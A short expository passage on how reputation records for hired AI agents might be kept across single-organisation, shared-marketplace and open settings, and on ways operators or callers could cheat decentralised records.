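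The answer probably depends on which of Reid and colleagues' three settings applies. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can keep its own records and bear its own losses. If several organisations share a marketplace with agreed rules, its operator could keep the records, hold the stakes and exclude dishonest agents. In an open environment, no central authority can do any of this, even though callers there know the least about the agents they hire.

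Tomašev and colleagues prefer decentralised records for such environments, but they list ways to cheat. One operator could create many fake agents to manipulate the ratings, or a caller could report false failures to ruin a competitor. A tamper-proof ledger would preserve these false reports as reliably as the true ones. A company could also replace its agent's model and keep the old model's reputation, unless somebody tested the agent again.
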